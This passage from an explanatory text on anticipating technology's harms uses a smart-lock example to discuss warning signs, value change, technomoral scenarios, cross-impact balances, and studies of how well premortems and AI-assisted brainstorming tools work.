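If a harm depends on an event that may never happen, and the maker could still respond in time if it did, the maker can treat that event as a warning sign. For example, the maker can't stop insurers from offering discounts, but it can check their policies every year to see whether they do.

| Method | Finding | Design requirement | Warning sign to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
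| Value scenario | Letting agents judge applicants by their entries | Landlords can't see or export tenants' entries | An agent asks an applicant for entry records |
| Futures wheel | Residents stop giving neighbours access | Residents can switch off the log | A large insurer mentions entry records in a policy |
| ATAM | Stored permissions help residents and thieves | Residents can delete a phone at the door | More than 2 in 100 locks lose contact with the server for a week |

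Like the indicators in the evaluation plan, each warning sign needs an action and a named person with the power to take it. The maker must also still be able to change the design when the sign appears. In year eight, the maker could still use a software update to stop recording entries, so it can wait to see what insurers do, but it has to include the button for deleting phones from the start.

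## When people's values change along with the technology

By year eight, however, the residents might not want the maker to stop recording entries. They may have grown used to checking who came home and when, and may suspect that a neighbour who switches off the log has something to hide. If the maker then asked in its yearly survey whether the log harmed anyone, most might say no, although the same people would have said yes at launch.

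People use their values to judge which outcomes are unwanted, and living with a technology for fifteen years can change those values. In *Ethics from Within*, Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2019) extend the control dilemma to values. They argue that while a technology is still easy to steer, nobody knows how it will affect the values by which people will later judge it.

*Value change* is a change over time in what people care about or in how much weight they give it. Sometimes people adopt a new value. *Future value change* (Hopster 2022) gives the example of sustainability, which people stated clearly and endorsed widely only from the last decades of the twentieth century. A more recent example is explainability, the idea that people should be able to find out why a computer reached its decision. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel 2022) describes it as a response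 to opaque machine-learning systems. Smart locks might lead people to value coming and going unrecorded, which they had little need to name when every door had a metal key.

People can also start to treat an existing value as more or less important. Safety came to matter more in nuclear power after accidents, and chastity has lost much of its moral importance in Western countries since the 1960s.

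A value can also keep its name and importance while people change their minds about what it requires. Hopster notes that privacy was once mainly about physical space and is now largely about information. *Exploring value change* (De Wildt and Schweizer, 2022) gives a less welcome example. When manufacturers introduced a "safe cigarette" with a better filter and less nicotine, being healthy came to mean smoking that cigarette rather than not smoking at all.

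The lock's designers would need to prepare for each of these changes differently. A switch that turns the log off will serve residents whether they come to care more or less about privacy. The switch is less help if the meaning of privacy changes. For example, deleting names from the log and keeping only times would satisfy people until someone worked out how to detect dementia from the times alone. Designers can't write a requirement for a value that nobody holds yet, so they have to make the lock possible to change later.

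### Writing a moral argument that hasn't happened yet

Most scenarios assume that people's values won't change. On a project page, 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, criticizes scenario writers for often treating moral beliefs as if technology couldn't affect them, and for describing futures in which nobody disagrees about anything. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010) proposed a remedy that later writers call the *technomoral scenario*, a story about how a technology and people's moral beliefs might change each other.

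Some researchers focus on what they call the soft impacts of technology. A hard impact is one that people can measure and agree is bad, such as a lock that jams during a fire. Soft impacts are changes in people's roles, responsibilities, norms or sense of who they are. For example, parents may come to expect a record of when a teenager got home, and people will disagree about whether that is a harm.

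Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, sets out the three steps of the method:

1. *Sketch the moral landscape.* The writers describe the technology and the beliefs, practices and rules that now bear on it, perhaps with some history.
2. *Generate possible controversies.* They list what the technology's supporters promise, the objections critics might raise, and the replies each side might give. For this they use a catalogue of arguments from past disputes about technology, known as NEST-ethics (for "new and emerging science and technology"). It covers doubts about whether the technology works, and also rights, harms, fair distribution and the good life.
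3. *Construct closure.* They judge which resolution of the dispute is most plausible and describe the moral beliefs and rules that result.

Arnaldi explains in *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios* that the writers can then repeat the second and third steps to go further into the future. They can also write two or more endings to one controversy and follow each one.

For the lock, the moral landscape would include the widespread belief that tenants may have guests without telling the landlord. It might also include the history of the caretaker who sat by the entrance and saw everyone come in. In the controversy, the maker promises fewer burglaries. Tenants reply that a log doesn't stop a burglar, that it invades their privacy, and that people who can't afford to move have no way to refuse it. When landlords point out that the caretaker always knew who had visited, tenants answer that the caretaker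 eventually forgot. A plausible closure is that the log stays but only the people who live in the flat can read it.

Ten years later this settlement leads to a new dispute. Families have become used to reading each other's entries, and a 15-year-old wants to delete hers. Her parents think people who live together have a right to know who is at home, which nobody had claimed when the locks were new. The designers would not have discovered this argument by asking today's tenants about landlords.

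Boenink and colleagues' own example concerns biomedical nanotechnology and the rules for medical experiments on human beings in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. According to Brey, they projected several changes in current practice. They understandably expected the rules to come under pressure. Doctors ask for consent before research begins, which assumes that they can tell research from treatment. A tiny sensor that guided a patient's treatment while constantly supplying data to researchers would make that difficult. Most of the twenty years have now passed, so comparing the scenario with what happened would be a rare chance to test the method.

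Without constraints, a scenario writer could invent almost any moral future. In a passage Arnaldi quotes, Boenink therefore advises writers to start from past interactions between technology and morality, reuse the arguments that recur in debates about them, and remember that some things change faster than others. For example, a landlord can rewrite the house rules in an afternoon, but the belief that a home is private may take generations to fade.

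Under Hopster's stricter test, a moral future is a *realistic possibility* only if it is compatible with what we know and also has positive support, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent. The idea that tenants without an entry record will look suspicious passes this test, because people without a credit history already have trouble borrowing money. A future in which people come to think it immoral to lock a door at all probably fails because little supports it, even though nothing we know rules it out.

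In most of these projects, researchers write the scenarios and other people respond to them. Arnaldi proposes letting the public help write them, with each group drafting four versions that differ in how society deals with responsibility. In the first, society punishes whoever is at fault. In the second, it compensates victims regardless of who is to blame. In the third, it expects people to hold back when they can't rule out harm, and in the fourth, it has everyone involved share responsibility from the start. If a burglar opens a door with a stolen phone, the resident, the maker or an insurer might have to pay, depending on the version.

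Brey's main criticism is that the method helps people predict moral debates but not judge them. The public may never argue about a serious problem because it is hidden inside a complicated product, or may argue fiercely about a problem that doesn't exist because people have misunderstood the product. Most tenants, for example, will never learn which of the maker's staff can read the log, so a realistic scenario might contain no controversy about it. Boenink and colleagues would accept part of this criticism. They insist that describing a possible moral change is different from evaluating it, and they set out only to describe. A team that uses the method therefore still needs someone to ask what people ought to be arguing about.

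### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

Kudina and Verbeek think technomoral scenarios are too speculative to be reliable. They are also dissatisfied with treating new technology as a social experiment, because they think it means giving up on anticipating the technology's effects. They propose studying how values are changing now, while people are getting to know a technology.

They studied how people gave new meanings to privacy in online discussions of the Google Glass spectacles. Glass was well suited to this because it raised questions that older ideas of privacy didn't settle. Someone who sits in a café has accepted that strangers will see her, but it is less clear that she has accepted being filmed by a man who seems only to be looking in her direction.

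Kudina and Verbeek claim only modest anticipation, based on what people are already saying. This makes their conclusions easier to check than a story set in 2030, but limits how far ahead they can look. People who comment online are not typical of everyone a device will affect, and few people owned Glass at the time. Glass never became an ordinary consumer product, so the discussion shows how people reacted to the prospect of it, but not how they would have thought about privacy after ten years among people who wore it. The lock's designers could do something similar by reading tenants' forums every few months. They would probably notice a new complaint early, but people who had stopped complaining would be harder to spot.

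### Which futures hold together

When several developments influence one another, it is hard to tell from a story whether all of them could last. De Wildt and Schweizer check this with *cross-impact balances*. They first choose the factors that matter and list the possible states of each. For every pair of factors, they then score, from −3 to 3, how strongly each state of one directly discourages or encourages each state of the other. A computer goes through every combination of states and adds up the scores acting on each factor. A combination is *consistent* if no factor is pushed harder towards another state than towards the one it is in.

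A version for the lock needs only two factors: residents' concern for privacy (strong or weak) and the sharing of logs with the police (rare or common). Suppose strong concern encourages rare sharing, because the maker fears losing customers, and weak concern encourages common sharing. Suppose also that rare sharing keeps concern strong, because each case is still a scandal, while common sharing weakens it, because people get used to it. Each influence scores 2 for the state it encourages and −2 for the opposite state.

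| Concern | Sharing | Concern is pushed towards | Sharing is pushed towards | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Rare | Strong | Rare | Yes |
| Weak | Common | Weak | Common | Yes |
| Strong | Common | Weak | Rare | No |
| Weak | Rare | Strong | Common | No |

Two opposite futures are internally consistent. In one, residents guard their privacy and the police seldom see a log. In the other, the police see logs all the time and hardly anyone minds.

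Now suppose that common sharing provokes people instead of wearing them down, and so pushes concern towards strong. Weak concern and common sharing are then no longer consistent, because concern would rise. Strong concern and common sharing are also inconsistent, because strong concern still pushes sharing towards rare. Only the future with strong concern and rare sharing remains.

The designers' view of the future therefore depends on whether people get used to police access or rebel against it. The designers could look for evidence, for example in how customers of other companies reacted as police requests became routine.

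If the designers also decided that rare sharing makes people relax, they would find no consistent future. Strong concern would make sharing rare, people would stop worrying, sharing would become common again, and the resulting anger would restart the cycle. This may be the most believable story of the four, but the consistency rule excludes it because none of its states can last. A team that finds no consistent combination should check for a cycle before concluding that it has made a mistake.

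With two factors, a person can do this on paper. De Wildt and Schweizer used ten factors to study whether owners of voice assistants, such as Amazon's Alexa, will tell visitors that a device in the room may be listening. The factors included the importance of privacy and of "sociality" (how far owners feel responsible for telling their guests), and how strictly governments enforce privacy rules. Of the 5,184 possible combinations, 12 were consistent.

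These 12 are small variations on two futures. In six of them, governments enforce the rules at least moderately, manufacturers provide good privacy controls, friends accept the devices, and both values have low importance. In the other six, enforcement is weak, the controls are poor, friends are unhappy, and both values have high importance. De Wildt and Schweizer conclude that a way to tell visitors about the device matters most where governments don't enforce privacy rules.

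De Wildt and Schweizer treat a value as important when many problems are connected with it, which is why privacy is unimportant in the future that protects it best. Low importance in their results means that people have little to worry about, not that they have given up worrying. None of the 12 scenarios combines weak enforcement with low concern, so resignation doesn't appear among them. But this depends on the influence scores, which came from published research and discussions with one expert. Someone who thought that people get used to poor protection would have scored the influences differently, and might have found a future in which they had.

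De Wildt and Schweizer's other case is gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. A gene drive that makes most mosquito offspring male could reduce malaria, but having fewer mosquitoes might also disturb food chains and pollination. They found 36 consistent scenarios, and in every one either public health or ecological stability was a serious concern. They therefore expect the technology to remain controversial and warn companies that investing in it may remain risky.

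Twelve of the 5,184 combinations are consistent, but that share doesn't measure how likely any of the twelve is. De Wildt and Schweizer call their results suggestive at best as predictions. They think the method is better for explaining how values might change and for getting people to discuss their assumptions. They also acknowledge that it represents something like an average person. If landlords came to care less about privacy and tenants more, a single factor called "concern" could stay the same. The method also can't produce a new value, because the team fixes the list of factors at the start. A technomoral scenario is better for exploring new values, since its writers can add to the story whenever an argument leads somewhere unexpected.

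### Whose values should judge the lock

Suppose the designers conclude that most tenants in 2038 probably won't mind if the landlord reads the log. They still have to decide whether that makes it acceptable to build a lock that lets landlords read it. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, treats this as a separate question because explaining how values change is largely independent of judging whether the change is good.

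The designers could judge by today's values, which are the only ones they can examine directly, and today's tenants can tell them when they have misunderstood. But people in the past were just as sure of their own standards. Hopster mentions that having a child outside marriage was a serious moral matter in England until the early twentieth century and arguably has no moral significance there now. An engineer designing for the values of 1900 would have built some of that condemnation into the product.

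Today's values may also give no clear answer. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel argue that new technologies disrupt morality partly by leaving people unsure what is right. One of their historical cases is brain death. Once a machine could keep a patient breathing after the brain had permanently stopped working, doctors and families had to decide whether the patient was still alive, and the old signs of death didn't help.

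Judging by future values would respect the people who will live with the lock, but the lock will have helped to form those values. If a product makes people approve of it, their approval is weak evidence that the product was good for them. The designers also don't know what people will value in 2038, and a company that has to guess will be tempted to guess whatever suits its plans.

A third possibility is to rely on values that people would hold both before and after the change. Tenants in 2026 and 2038 may disagree about whether a landlord should know who stayed the night. They would probably agree that nobody should lose a flat for refusing to be recorded, that the maker shouldn't lie about who reads the log, and that a violent former partner shouldn't be able to use it. There may be a good deal of such agreement. *An Interpretation of Value Change*, a philosophical study of the debate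 over climate change and energy, argues that values change through gradual reinterpretation rather than through a clash between generations.

People can also use values that survive a change in technology to judge a new understanding that comes with it. Smokers cared about their health both before and after the "safe cigarette" appeared, so they could have asked how many people who smoked it still fell ill, whatever advertisers had come to mean by "healthy".

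But this standard is too weak to be the only one. Sustainability was not a widely held value before the change, so people who relied only on surviving values would have had to ignore it. A prejudice, however, can survive for centuries. It seems best to treat surviving values as a minimum any design has to meet, and to keep arguing about other values.

Designers can make some of that argument less urgent by choosing a lock that people could accept however their values change. If the lock records nothing until the resident switches on the log, a tenant who likes logs in 2038 can start one with a single tap. But a tenant who dislikes logs could find that a lock that records from the first day has already shown the landlord years of private entries, and deleting them later wouldn't undo that. Any version of the lock would still influence people's values to some extent, because people tend to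 think of the default setting as normal. A log that is off by default will probably help preserve the old idea of privacy.

### Getting used to harm

A serious objection to taking future values into account at all is that people can get used to almost anything, especially if they can't change it. Tenants who object to the log in the first year, and learn that objecting changes nothing, may have stopped objecting by the fifth. If their silence counts as a change in values, a company can excuse nearly any harm by continuing it for long enough. It could even use a technomoral scenario to argue in advance that everyone will come to accept the harm.

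Part of the reply is that predicting a change doesn't commit anyone to approving of it. A designer who foresees that tenants will stop minding the log has found a possible danger and may decide to prevent it. Hopster recommends using scenarios of value change in this way. Decision-makers should concentrate on realistic possibilities that would be especially harmful, as some climate scientists now advise, and spend less effort on working out exactly how likely each future is.

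The other part is to look at how people came to accept the product. Their acceptance counts for more if they knew what the lock recorded and could have refused it without moving house. The maker can test this by offering tenants the same flat at the same rent with the log switched off. If many accept, they had stayed silent because they were resigned to the log. If hardly any do, they may really have changed their minds, and designers who overruled them would be imposing the values of 2026 on people who no longer share them.

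The test becomes less reliable with time. In a building where every flat has had a log for twelve years, a young tenant may turn down the offer because she has never lived without one and can't picture what she would gain. The maker needs evidence that doesn't depend on what people are used to, such as how many applicants lost a flat because of their entries, or how many people a former partner traced through the log. The designers' notes from launch should also say why they considered each outcome a harm. A manager who wants to relax a threshold in year eight then has to explain whether that reason no longer applies or people have just stopped complaining.

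## What studies show about the effect of scenarios

Suppose the lock's designers spend two days on scenarios and then add a keyhole. They will probably feel the time was well spent, but they might have added the keyhole anyway. To find out whether scenarios make a difference, researchers have to choose an outcome and compare it between people who used scenarios and people who didn't.

Researchers could measure the effect of scenarios in four ways. They could count *ideas*, since a team with scenarios might list twelve possible harms where another team lists seven. They could assess a team's *reasoning*, for example whether a team designing a door lock considered tenants before choosing a design. They could check whether the *design* changed. Or they could wait fifteen years and count how many people were *harmed*. The people who live with the lock care most about this last measure, and better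 results on the other three don't guarantee less harm. A team can list twelve harms and still build the same lock, or add a keyhole that jams in winter. But researchers can count ideas in an afternoon, and most of the studies measure either ideas or reasoning.

### More ideas

In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington studied *prospective hindsight*, in which people imagine that a future event has already happened and then explain it. Using it, the designers would say, "It's 2034 and the lock has failed. Why?" instead of asking why the lock might fail. The psychologist Gary Klein turned this into the *premortem*, in which a team imagines the failure of its own project before starting work. In *Performing a project premortem* (2007), Klein wrote that prospective hindsight increases people's "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", a widely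 repeated figure that comes from the 1989 experiment.

The experiment doesn't support the word "correctly", because Mitchell and colleagues did not assess how good people's reasons were. Jason Collins explains in *The premortem* that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. If the lock's designers would normally think of ten reasons for a failure, they might think of thirteen in a premortem, but the extra three could all be worthless. Collins calls the academic literature on the premortem thin.

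Other researchers give people examples of harm to start from. For *Farsight* (2024), Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts, the instructions that turn a general language model into a particular application. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about possible harms as they worked, but none of the other six did. One engineer said it was hard to imagine the harms without knowing how people would use the tool. The researchers used the interviews to design Farsight, a plug-in that shows developers news reports of AI failures similar to their own project. It also uses a language model to suggest possible uses, the people affected and the harms. The interviews suggest that developers need help imagining harms, but they don't show whether Farsight helps.

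In *Blip*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) tested a tool of the same name that uses a language model to find and summarise articles about the bad effects technology has had. Nine computer scientists who worked on social media, voice assistants or virtual reality listed as many undesirable consequences of their field as they could, first from memory, then with an online search and finally with Blip. They had up to 15 minutes for each step and moved on sooner if they ran out of ideas.

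| Step | New consequences, on average | Areas of life they covered, out of 10 | Minutes spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory | 6.11 | 4.11 | 7.5 |
| Online search | 3.88 | 2.78 | 8.2 |
| Blip | 7.00 | 5.00 | 10.5 |

Participants added the most with Blip even though it came last, when they had already given the obvious answers. They spent longer on it, but they also found more per minute than by searching (0.67 against 0.47). Because everyone followed the same order, the study can't show how much Blip would help someone who started with it. With several thousand summaries of harm available, it is not surprising that participants found something to add. Such a catalogue works best for harms that have already happened elsewhere. The lock's designers could learn about Kevo from it, but not about an insurer who looks for signs of dementia.

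In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) compared teams in ten workshops with 54 people in total. Each team listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and proposed remedies for the risks. Six teams considered a chatbot that provides companionship, and four considered a system that monitors patients' kidneys and helps allocate transplants. Some teams drew a futures wheel. Others used *empathy mapping*, in which a team writes down what a particular person would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. Two of the chatbot teams brainstormed freely, as a comparison. Half of the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, past incidents or help with sorting their notes. Five raters who worked in law or AI engineering then scored each idea.

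The scores for the risks were as follows:

| Measure | Chatbot, without AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidneys, without AI | Kidneys, with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Probability (1–7) | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.99 | 4.88 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| Ease of engaging with the idea (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 3.72 |
| Uniqueness to this product (1–3) | 1.87 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.96 |
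| Novelty (1–3) | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| Number of risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |

For the chatbot, AI help significantly raised the first four scores but made no clear difference to uniqueness or novelty. For the kidney system, it significantly raised only uniqueness, though raters also thought the AI-assisted teams' remedies slightly more effective (3.85 against 3.68). The chatbot teams with AI produced 242 benefits, risks and remedies in total, 48 per cent more than the 163 produced by those without it. The kidney teams produced 138 with AI and 98 without, a difference of 41 per cent, although the paper's text gives it as 22 per cent.

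Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions, and most people know more about chatbots than about transplants. Their tool ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the result for kidney transplants may not hold for the much stronger models available now. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Teams mostly turned to it when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant noticed that people under time pressure became less critical of its answers. The researchers observed that the risks people thought of themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the AI mostly suggested ways the product itself could go wrong. Social and long-term risks are at least as important for a lock that should last fifteen years.

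The paper also states that the structured methods had a clear advantage over free brainstorming. Its scores for the chatbot's risks support this for empathy mapping but not for the futures wheel:

| Method | Plausibility (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free brainstorming | 3.72 | 3.34 | 1.79 |
| Empathy mapping | 4.03 | 3.61 | 1.90 |
| Futures wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 3.40 | 1.83 |
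| Futures wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 3.44 | 1.71 |
| Futures wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 3.46 | 1.80 |

The order was different for the kidney system, where raters considered the risks from every ring of the futures wheel (3.95, 3.88 and 3.52) more severe than those from empathy mapping (3.30). No team brainstormed freely about this system, so there is no baseline for either method.

Plausibility scores fell with each outward ring of the futures wheel, as expected for longer chains of consequences. But people use the wheel to find remote consequences, so a low score doesn't necessarily count against it.

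A bigger problem is that each combination of product, method and AI help had only one workshop. For example, only one group of five people used the futures wheel with AI, on one afternoon. If that group included an unusually imaginative lawyer, a reader would mistake the lawyer's ideas for an effect of the method or the tool. Scoring hundreds of ideas doesn't solve this, because they came from only ten teams.

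### Better reasoning

A long list of harms doesn't help a team that reasons badly about them. In *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023) tried to measure the quality of decisions, and believe they were the first to do so for scenarios in early design. They describe an earlier study by Bodin and colleagues that looked at decision-making style. After scenario planning, participants decided less spontaneously but more intuitively, and depended more on others, which could make their decisions better or worse.

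Parolin and colleagues recruited 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students. Everyone first read a report on two product concepts, with figures for cost, sales and carbon footprint, and had ten minutes to choose one. They then rated their own decision-making by saying how much they agreed with 16 statements, such as "I understood the context of the decision I was being asked to make". Next they read a second report and chose between two new concepts. This report had the same format as the first for 19 people, while the other 28 received a version that also described two future scenarios for each concept. Everyone then answered the questionnaire again.

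The researchers grouped the answers into seven good practices and compared how much each group's ratings had changed, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Practice | Change without scenarios | Change with scenarios | Difference | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Structured approach | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.929 |
| Clear criteria | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.383 |
| Attention to biases | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.858 |
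| Alternatives considered | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 0.788 |
| Uncertainty considered | −0.32 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.375 |
| Awareness of impact | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.778 |
| Transparency | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.000 |

The *p-value* is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if scenarios had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is below 0.05. The scenario group did better in six of the seven practices, but the differences were small and none was significant. (The last p-value must be a mistake, because this test gives exactly 1 only when both groups change by the same amount. Recalculating from the published averages and spreads doesn't make any of the seven significant.)

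Ratings that favour scenarios on six of seven practices are only weak evidence of an effect. If scenarios had no effect and each practice were equally likely to go either way, at least six would favour scenarios about 6 per cent of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because the same people rated all seven practices and someone in a good mood will rate several of them higher. Of the 16 statements, the one about understanding the context came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.063, but about one in 16 should come that close by chance.

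In three of the six practices, the scenario group didn't improve and came out ahead only because the other group got worse. People who read the same kind of report twice may have become bored and rated themselves lower. Any new material might have prevented this, whether or not it was about the future.

Everyone in the study answered the questionnaire twice, so people who always rate themselves highly couldn't distort the comparison much. The group without scenarios shows the effect of practice alone. The researchers assigned the students to groups at random but divided the employees by position and knowledge of sustainability. The students could talk within their groups while analysing the concepts, so one persuasive student could have influenced many of the ratings.

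The main weakness is that participants judged their own reasoning. Someone who has just read about two possible futures will find it easier to agree that they "considered uncertainty", even if the scenarios didn't change their choice. The paper doesn't report which concepts people chose, and because the choice involved a trade-off between profit and carbon, there was no correct answer to compare them with. The researchers also wrote the scenarios themselves, so the study can't show what people gain from writing or discussing their own. Considering alternatives was the only practice that declined, possibly because the scenario group had more to read in the same ten minutes.

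None of this shows that scenarios don't work. If they improve people's attention to uncertainty by 0.46 points, researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, but Parolin and colleagues had 28 and 19. They reasonably call their results initial evidence and ask for larger experiments. However, they also conclude that scenarios tend to produce better decisions, which these data can't establish.

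Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, also relied on self-ratings. They asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to draw a plan for assessing the risks of an AI product. RiskLens then showed participants past incidents that might be relevant, with invented scenarios of how something similar could happen to their product, and let them revise their plans. Participants rated the revised plans higher on all 11 dimensions, including clarity, rigour and confidence. One said the first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling", and that the incident reports made it easier to defend. However, people seldom rate their second draft below their first, and the study had no comparison group. Participants might have improved their plans just as much by thinking about them for another hour.

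The RiskLens researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o, compare the incidents that RiskLens recommended with those from a simpler text search. GPT-4o preferred RiskLens in 86.2 per cent of cases, and in 91.4 per cent after the researchers added features that participants had suggested. The rise doesn't show that the recommendations got better, because GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens, and the researchers changed the judging criteria along with the features. In a sample of 50 comparisons, the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 86 per cent of the time. These results are some evidence that the incidents were relevant, but not that people reasoned better after reading them.

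Feeling better about a decision can even be a bad sign. In the workshops Govers and colleagues ran, members of the chatbot teams with AI help felt more confident about assessing risks than those without it (3.80 against 3.03 out of 5) and less anxious (1.77 against 2.47). They were also more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend (2.74 against 1.97). The researchers count these as improvements, which is right if the teams had learned that the risks were manageable. But a team may also feel reassured because it has written a remedy beside every risk, even though no one has built any of the remedies yet.

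*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports that premortems reduce overconfidence but lead people to blame an imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. For example, the lock's designers might blame the lockout of 2034 on a recession that bankrupted the company. That could well be true, but it gives them less reason to reconsider the keyhole, which they control.

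### Changed designs

Designers sometimes change a product after working with scenarios. The Square Kilometre Array team revised parts of its software after a scenario-based review, and some of the people who had modelled a safer phone for homeless young people changed their models in response to the stories. But no similar team did the same task without scenarios, so nobody knows how many of these changes an ordinary review would have produced.

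In the second Blip study, Pang and colleagues asked six doctoral students to look for consequences relevant to their own projects. In about 13 minutes, the students bookmarked an average of 7.67 articles. One was working on a model that would adapt to users' preferences and had not expected this to have any bad consequences. After reading that too much personalisation might reduce creativity, the student said the team should perhaps think more about the feature. The study ended there, so it doesn't show whether the team reconsidered the feature or changed the design.

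All six students thought Blip would be useful to others in their area, but only four thought it useful for their own project and three said they would use it again. A robotics researcher felt unqualified to deal with economic inequality, and another student doubted that considering social effects was part of the job. Pang and colleagues conclude that a tool won't change this unless incentives and research culture also change. The same could happen at the lock's maker if an engineer thinks of the problem with the landlord and the log but assumes the legal department will handle it.

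### How old forecasts turned out

Researchers can also compare what people expected of a technology decades ago with what happened. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, did this for predictions by Americans. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts in a field did no better than other people, and general technical expertise helped slightly at best. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

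Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than they predicted the technologies themselves. This makes it harder to avoid harm through forecasting, because harms are among those effects. The lock's designers can probably predict that more doors will open by phone in 2035, but they will find it harder to predict how landlords will use the records.

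In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the early scenario writers Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* and judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. If "very likely" meant even a 75 per cent chance, about 75 should have come true. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50 per cent. Albright asks whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, made computing easier to predict.

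Fye and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data. Experts' forecasts were the most accurate about whether a development would happen, while forecasts made with quantitative methods were the most accurate about when. Forecasters were as likely to expect a development too late as too early, so designers can't correct a forecast date by adding a few years.

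These success rates depend on how strictly the researchers scored the forecasts. Wise counted predictions that were still coming true as successes, while Albright required the innovation to have arrived by 2000. Some old predictions are also so vague that a judge has to decide what they meant, a problem Fye and colleagues found most often in government documents.

All three studies checked forecasts, and their results can't be applied directly to explorative scenarios. For those, researchers could check whether a team's scenarios included the harms that occurred. Suppose the lock's designers listed 40 possible harms at launch, and five serious harms have occurred by year fifteen, three of which were on the list. The designers foresaw three of the five, but the other 37 harms on their list have not occurred. Researchers would need both figures, because a team could easily improve the first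 by listing 400 harms.

Even then, the designers may have prevented some of the 37 scenarios by acting on them. If they imagined a lockout and added a keyhole, nobody would be locked out, and the scenario would look like a false alarm.

### Harm avoided

None of these studies measures how much harm scenarios prevent. If a warning leads designers to prevent a harm, no one can observe whether it would have happened otherwise, so researchers would have to compare many products designed using scenarios with many designed without them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30 per cent of designs cause a serious unwanted outcome within fifteen years, and that scenarios would reduce this to 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a large effect, researchers would need to follow about 290 products in each group for fifteen years. If scenarios reduced a rarer harm from 3 per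 cent to 2 per cent, researchers would need about 3,800 products in each group.

Companies probably wouldn't let researchers decide at random which products get scenarios. If researchers compared volunteers with everyone else, the volunteers would probably have been more careful to begin with. Teams that have discussed possible harms may also look harder for them after launch, and so record more harm than other teams even if their products caused less.

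A shorter experiment could measure whether scenarios change designs and simulate some of the harm. Researchers would give many teams the same brief for a lock and randomly assign half of them to discuss scenarios, while the rest spent the same time on an ordinary design review. Engineers who didn't know which group each team was in would then build a working model of each lock, shut down the server and test whether a family could get in. If half of the designs from the review group passed and 80 per cent of those from the scenario group did, about 36 teams in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The scenarios would have to leave out the server failure, because otherwise the experiment would show only that designers can respond to a hint.

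## Trade-offs in using scenarios to avoid harm

Without results from such an experiment, the lock's designers have to decide for themselves how strange their scenarios should be, how many to write, when to discuss them and which warnings to act on. They also have to decide how much time to spend on distant possibilities when the lock already has problems.

### Believable or surprising

People find a scenario believable when it resembles what they already expect. Designers who write only believable scenarios will therefore describe problems they would probably have planned for anyway, such as a storm, a flat battery or a slow server. A stranger scenario could teach them more, but a manager can dismiss it as something that would never happen.

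One way to handle the trade-off between plausibility and challenge is to test a scenario's steps and its ending separately. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that does this. It accepts a scenario as plausible only if each event is possible when it happens, the events are connected, and everyone who acts has a reason to. It accepts the scenario as challenging only if the ending differs from what the organisation expects.

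Abdelwahed and colleagues use a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972 as their running example. The company expected the oil-producing countries to stay united and the Middle East to stay at peace, so the program rejects every story that ends that way. It accepts one in which war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the producers respond with an embargo. The researchers chose these events knowing what happened in 1973, so the example illustrates the tests but can't show that they would have helped Shell.

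The lock's designers could apply the same tests by hand. Suppose they choose a surprising ending, in which the tenants themselves ask the landlord to read the log. Thieves keep taking parcels from the hallway. The landlord offers to check who came in, the tenants vote to allow it until the thefts stop, and afterwards nobody remembers to end the arrangement. A manager who rejects this ending has to say which step is wrong. As with any detailed story, the designers shouldn't present this one as a forecast. They should also leave room for accidents, since some problems happen by chance.

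### A few detailed scenarios or many thin ones

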